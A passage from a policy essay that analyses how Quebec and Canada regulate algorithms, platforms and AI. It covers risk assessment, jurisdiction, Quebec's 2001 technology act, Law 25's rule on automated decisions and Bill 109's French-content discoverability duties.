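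### Does risk-based law miss the wider harms?

Risk assessment suits dangers like those of a defective product, where one can identify the injury, count the victims and test a repair. Trudel himself compares platforms to medicines. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but no such trial can establish how many French songs a streaming service should recommend in Quebec. That depends on what Quebecers want for their culture, and a service that is safe for every listener could still marginalize French music.

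C-34 is open to this objection because its list is so short. It doesn't cover an advertiser who hides job offers from women, or a campaign that drowns out an opponent with thousands of lawful but fake comments. The DSA handles this better because Article 34 includes discrimination and effects on public debate. Gautrais and colleagues also count multinationals' growing control over what the public learns as a collective risk. So a legislature can answer much of the objection by writing a longer list.

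A longer list is harder to agree on, though. It is fairly easy to agree that a feed shouldn't push a child towards self-harm, but much harder to agree on what a healthy public debate looks like. A broader definition of harm also gives a regulator more discretion over lawful speech. Owen argued for such power by asking members of Parliament, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" The answer is probably no, but Trudel treats the freedom to receive information as part of free expression, so he can't dismiss the worry about lawful speech so quickly.

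Even a long list of risks leads a company to ask how to make its system less harmful, not whether it should be free to profit from a whole population's data. Trudel's more recent idea of treating that data as a collective resource addresses the second question, but the 2023 proposals don't.

### Who checks the company's homework?

Under all these laws, the company writes the first assessment of its own risks, which looks rather like the self-regulation Trudel rejects. This is hard to avoid because the company knows its system best, but it also has a strong incentive to describe the risks as small and its precautions as adequate. The AI Act relies on companies the most, since Article 43 lets providers certify their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The DSA requires an outside auditor, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

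Drug companies run their own trials too, but a regulator with its own scientists checks the results. Gautrais and colleagues would give their regulator a similar power to approve precautions, which is stronger than a power to read reports. They don't clearly say that a company must wait for approval before launching a feature. Timing seems to matter. In the TikTok rewards case, the Commission could act within weeks, without first proving that the app had harmed anyone, because the company had skipped a compulsory assessment.

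Critics of C-34 have also asked who checks the regulator. In *OpenMedia to CHPC* (Schuler), the digital rights group OpenMedia asks Parliament to make the Digital Safety Commission more independent and to include the protection of rights in companies' safety plans. The second request would bring the bill closer to the DSA, which already makes platforms assess risks to free expression. It would also help reduce over-removal, because a company that hid every video about self-harm would have to account for hiding the helpful ones.

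The law would work only if the regulator had people who can read the code and the data. Quebec's privacy regulator had a 2023–24 budget of about $12.6 million, after a large increase, according to the joint report, and that money has to cover far more than algorithms. The DSA partly solves this problem by charging the largest platforms an annual fee for their own supervision (Article 43). The seven proposals contain nothing similar, and a regulator that couldn't afford to test an algorithm would have to rely on the company's account of how it works.

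## What can Quebec do by itself?

Quebec could probably enact most of the joint report's proposals on its own, because they deal with companies' civil liability, consumer protection and the work of provincial regulators. It has much less freedom to regulate broadcasters or internet providers, and it can't create crimes. Its freedom to regulate music and video recommendations is somewhere in between, and it has already passed a law on them.

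### How the constitution divides the work

The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers contracts, civil liability, consumer protection and much of privacy law. Quebec also controls its own public bodies. The federal Parliament has power over criminal law, and the courts have long held that it has power over broadcasting and telecommunications too. The Act doesn't mention algorithms, so if a law regulating them is challenged, a judge has to decide what the law is mainly about and which government has power over that subject. If valid federal and provincial laws conflict, the federal one prevails.

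Quebec has won some court cases over its power to regulate communications and lost others. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada let the province stop the cereal company Kellogg's from advertising to children with television cartoons, because the rule applied to the advertiser, not the station. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), the court upheld Quebec's general ban on advertising to children under 13. But the same court had ruled in the 1970s that Quebec could not license cable television companies. In 2021 Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled against a section of the Consumer Protection Act that would have made internet providers block unlicensed gambling sites. Quebec defended the section as consumer protection, but the judges considered it a law about telecommunications.

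On these precedents, Quebec could fairly safely require a social network to assess how its ranking affects children, since such a law would govern how a business treats its users. An order for internet providers to block the network would probably fail. Gautrais and colleagues mostly stay within provincial jurisdiction. For example, they decided against a special legal status for "ethical" hackers, partly because hacking is a criminal law matter.

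### What Trudel would have Quebec enact

Trudel's fullest list of proposals for Quebec is a joint one with Gautrais and Vermeys. Besides the online judges and the duties for platforms, the three want a public body to ensure that certain AI tools meet minimum conditions for deployment.

Trudel (2024), writing alone in *La loi canadienne sur la diffusion en continue en ligne*, goes further on culture. He says the law must require companies that configure devices sold here to give priority to local services and creators. He means home screens and factory settings, which few people change.

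The joint report gives two reasons to think a province can apply its laws to foreign companies. Since 2019, Quebec has required online services such as Netflix to collect its sales tax. In 2021, Canadian privacy authorities acted together against Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of photos from the web for a facial recognition tool. Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, ordered the company to stop collecting images of Quebecers without consent and to delete those it had. Both examples are encouraging, but judging whether a recommendation system is safe is much harder than counting subscriptions or finding a database of faces.

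### The 2001 technology act

Quebec's Act to establish a legal framework for information technology came into force in November 2001. Its main purpose was to help electronic commerce by ensuring that the law treated digital documents no worse than paper ones. It also protects some basic freedoms, and Gautrais and colleagues think several of these provisions fully apply to AI.

Article 2 lets people choose their technology as long as the choice respects the law, so a company can't escape an ordinary legal duty by handing a task to software. Under article 29, people generally can't force someone else to acquire a particular technology in order to send or receive a document. Article 35, which the paper cites on automated decisions, requires businesses that sell through a preprogrammed system to give customers a way to prevent or correct mistakes. If they don't, a court may cancel the sale.

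The strictest provisions, articles 40 to 45, deal with identity and biometrics. A company that wants to build a database of faces or fingerprints must tell the Commission d'accès à l'information before using it, and the commission can forbid it. In February 2025 the commission stopped the grocery company Metro from launching a facial recognition database to catch shoplifters, because the company did not plan to get shoppers' express consent. This resembles the scrutiny Trudel admires in medicine, since the regulator could act before the system had harmed anybody. It also supports the view, put forward in 2023, that the act could apply to "smart" cameras in shops.

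The act is weaker on platforms. It ties liability to control, so a company that only stores or transmits other people's documents is largely exempt unless it knows of illegal activity. Under Article 27, an intermediary also has no general duty to monitor what passes through its service. In 2023 a Quebec judge ordered Google to pay $500,000 to a man because its search results kept linking to a false claim that he was a convicted child abuser. The judge held Google to its own obligations as a search service, not those of the claim's author. According to the joint report, this was the one exception in a small body of Quebec case law that otherwise favours intermediaries.

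Gautrais and colleagues think the act needs updating because control over data has changed. Article 22 assumes that a host learns about a problem after someone else has caused it. But a large platform controls its users' data from the start and can look for dangers in advance, so the authors would add article 22.1. The act also regulates how people transfer, keep, consult and transmit documents. AI does something else, which the authors call making data talk. They would add the "processing" of data as a fifth operation, and they consider the act a natural place for general rules on AI.

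Articles 47 to 62 of the act regulate digital certificates, which seemed the obvious way to prove identity online in 2001. The authors report that these articles have produced no case law. The authors would also give a bigger role to the act's harmonisation committee, which could write guides and bring regulators together. A 2021 law widened the committee's mandate, but they find that its work overlaps with that of another government committee.

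### Law 25 and automated decisions

Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, contains the province's most direct rule on algorithms. Since September 2023, the rule has applied to businesses and public bodies when they use personal information to make a decision about someone by software alone.

Suppose an online lender's software refuses a woman's loan application and no employee looks at it. The lender must tell her, no later than when it announces the refusal, that the decision was automated. If she asks, it must tell her which personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and that she can have mistakes in her information corrected. She must also have a chance to present her side to an employee who can review the decision, though the employee doesn't have to change it.

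The rule doesn't apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision, and companies may disagree with the regulator about how much involvement is enough. The rule also doesn't let the woman refuse automated treatment in advance. More importantly for Trudel's argument, she only learns about her own case. If the software refused women more often than men with the same income, her explanation might not reveal it. It is also unclear whether each choice of a video for a user's feed counts as a "decision", and explaining every choice would hardly be practical. Gautrais and colleagues ask whether Quebec should go beyond Law 25 and article 35 as automated decisions spread.

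Law 25 also regulates default rules directly. A company that collects personal information through a product with privacy settings must set them to the highest level of confidentiality by default. The legislature exempted cookies, which Trudel uses as an example of how a technical default can go too far.

Companies that break the rule on automated decisions risk an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Quebec could use the same scale for platforms, which would fill the largest gap in the joint report's proposals. Collecting such a penalty from a foreign company might still be difficult.

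### The AI law that Quebec has not passed

In April 2023 the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, its advisory council on innovation, to lead a non-partisan discussion on how to govern AI. Nearly 250 experts took part. The council's final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024), recommended that the province adopt a framework law on AI.

Two months earlier, the joint report had instead favoured putting general rules on AI in the 2001 act. A thematic dossier of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) also lists Gautrais among its experts, so he was involved in both projects. A separate law would be easier for the public to find and understand, but an addition to the 2001 act would fit better with the existing rules on documents, liability and biometrics, and it might need less new machinery.

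As of December 2026, neither plan appears to have become law or even been introduced in the National Assembly as a government bill. Any bill not passed before the assembly dissolved for the 5 October election would have died. *Élections : quelle place pour l'IA au Québec?* (Hébert-Bernier, 2026), published a month before the vote, reports that the main parties still disagreed about the place of AI in society and the state.

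IVADO (2026), a Montreal AI research consortium, announced in August that four parties with seats in the assembly had endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for AI in politics, which IVADO wrote with CEIMIA. The parties promised, among other things, not to use AI to make or spread content likely to mislead voters. The code was quicker to arrange before an election than a statute would have been, but Trudel considers this kind of self-regulation insufficient without a law behind it.

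Quebec has legislated on narrower problems. In late 2024 it passed a law that lets a judge quickly order people or companies to stop sharing an intimate image without consent. The law matches the joint report's call for faster justice in such cases, although it is hard to say whether the report influenced it. The government has also issued principles for how public bodies use AI. In culture, a committee concluded that Quebec needs its own AI strategy, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Culture* (2026).

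### What Ottawa did after its AI bill lapsed

Quebec can't simply leave AI to Ottawa, because the federal government has no general AI law either. Its 2022 attempt, part of a larger privacy bill called C-27, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Gautrais and colleagues found the AI part nebulous because it left so much to later regulations. The bill lapsed in 2025. In April of that year, CSQ (2025), a Quebec federation of unions, called on federal party leaders to commit to a new framework law, pointing out that billions in public money were going into the industry.

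Ottawa chose a national strategy instead. In June 2026, Droit-inc published a legal commentary on the strategy titled *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* ("a structure without a regulatory framework"). Ottawa is also pursuing narrower laws, including Bill C-34 on online safety. Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026) covers planned reforms on privacy, AI chatbots and other online services, and a federal initiative called "IA pour tous" (AI for all). The government plans to have a single digital regulator enforce both online safety and privacy rules, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Un nouveau organisme chapeautera la nouvelle législation sur le numérique* (2026).

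Quebec has considerable freedom to legislate, since there is no federal AI statute for a provincial one to contradict. That freedom may shrink as Ottawa passes narrower laws. A platform could then have to submit one risk assessment to a federal regulator and another to Quebec, and it could reasonably complain if the requirements differed.

### French-language content as a test case

Governments in Canada have gone furthest in regulating recommendations in the area of French-language culture. The federal Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended broadcasting law to internet services. The Act states general objectives and leaves the CRTC, the federal broadcasting regulator, to turn them into obligations after public hearings. Trudel approves of this method because a regulator can revise detailed requirements faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

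Trudel also supports the purpose. He argues that home screens and default settings have "effects of censorship" on works from minority communities, even though almost every song or film is available somewhere online. "Censorship" is a strong word for a low ranking, since listeners can still search for the song. He makes the more moderate point that people can't choose works they never come across.

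Trudel's main criticism concerns a clause that forbids the CRTC to require a particular algorithm or source code. He says this makes the regulator deal with today's problems using the last century's tools, and he suspects that legislators thought software was neutral. The clause may do less damage than he fears, because the act also says that services should make sure their means of controlling programming produce results that let people discover Canadian works. The CRTC could therefore set a result and let each company decide how to reach it, which would fit Trudel's own preference for laws that state objectives. It would still need enough access to the companies' systems, or to their results, to check that they had complied. The CRTC was going ahead with its rules on Canadian content in August 2026, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Diffusion en continu* (2026).

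Quebec's legislature unanimously adopted Bill 109 on 11 December 2025, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). The act, *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025), adds a right to the "discoverability" of original French-language works to the province's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. A work is discoverable if it can easily be found among others, "in particular by a person not searching for it". The right applies only to the extent that other legislation provides, so its practical value depends on the rest of the act.

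Section 20 lets the government set the quantity or proportion of French-language works that a platform must offer, and impose obligations on how it recommends, promotes or displays them. The second power matters more, because a service could add thousands of French-language songs to its catalogue and never recommend one. Section 20 has no equivalent of the federal clause on algorithms. Other sections require makers of televisions and connected devices to give access to certain platforms with French-language content, and let the government regulate how visible those platforms are. This is very close to what Trudel asked for in 2024.

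A company can negotiate an agreement of up to four years that replaces some of these obligations, as long as the alternative achieves the act's objectives at least as well. This resembles the co-regulation that Trudel has supported since 2010. But outsiders will find it harder to check the results, because the Bureau that oversees compliance is part of the culture ministry and the public has no right to see the documents in which platforms report on what they offer and what people watch. The joint report's risk assessments, by contrast, would be public.

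The penalties are also small. According to the law firm Cassels, a company faces up to $15,000 for each day of non-compliance, which is about $5.5 million for a full year. Fasken (2026), another law firm, says that defying a minister's order carries a fine of $30,000 to $300,000. For a company the size of Netflix or Spotify, paying either sum might cost less than redesigning its recommendations. In Trudel's terms, the act creates a fairly weak legal risk.

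In January 2026 the government still had to create the Bureau and write the regulations, as Fasken noted. The act sets no percentage. During the election campaign the Parti Québécois proposed requiring 30% French-language content on large platforms, according to *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* (Plante, 2026). Requiring 30% of recommendations would be much more ambitious than requiring 30% of the catalogue, because songs in French had only 8% of streaming plays in Quebec in 2022.

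Some people object that national content is the wrong place to start regulating recommendations. Hardly anyone defends a feed that pushes self-harm on a child, but whether a listener should hear more French songs is a question of taste and politics. A government that starts with national content may make people suspicious of later safety rules. A quota also wouldn't address Trudel's other worries, because a service could meet it with a feed that is just as addictive and collects just as much data. It could even backfire. YouTube argued during the federal debate that if it showed Canadian videos to viewers who skipped them, its software would learn to recommend those videos less, including abroad.

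There are good answers to part of this. The CRTC has long required French-language radio stations to play mostly French songs, even though listeners have always been able to change the station. A regulator can also check a quota more easily than it can measure manipulation, because it only has to count songs. The unanimous vote suggests that French was the only subject on which Quebec's parties could agree to regulate platforms.

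The stronger reason for doubt is constitutional. Bill 109's preamble asserts that Quebec can legislate on activities under its authority whatever technology they involve. But Ottawa already treats streaming as broadcasting, and a company challenging the act would have an obvious precedent in Quebec's defeat over cable television. The province could reply that it is regulating culture and the sale of a service to consumers, and it might win. Duties to protect children from dangerous recommendations would have firmer support in *Irwin Toy*. Quebec has therefore acted first where its authority is more doubtful, and has not yet used its stronger powers over consumer protection and civil liability.

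### Is existing law enough?

Antoine Guilmain, a technology lawyer, gave Parliament advice that seems opposed to Trudel's. He argued that legislators should review and adapt existing law before writing new law for AI. This approach is attractive because privacy, consumer, discrimination and liability rules already apply to companies that use AI, and a new statute could duplicate them or define the technology in terms that soon go out of date.

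The joint report partly supports Guilmain. It reviews an existing act and finds that provisions from 2001 already apply to AI. In the Metro decision, one of those provisions worked against a technology that was barely practical when the legislature wrote it. The report also urges caution about laws written for a single technology, as Guilmain does. He and Trudel may not differ much on method.

They disagree about how much is missing. Existing law works best when a person knows about a decision and can complain, or when a company has to notify a regulator, as with biometric databases. Neither the 2001 act nor Law 25 requires a platform to look for the dangers of its recommendations in general or to let an independent expert test them. A court could stretch the general duty not to harm others to cover some of these cases, but only after the harm was done and after years of litigation. For platforms,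 adapting the law would mean adding the duties that Gautrais and colleagues propose. Guilmain's advice is a good reason to put those duties in the 2001 act, but it does little to justify further delay, since Quebec's justice ministry has had a review of that act since November 2023.
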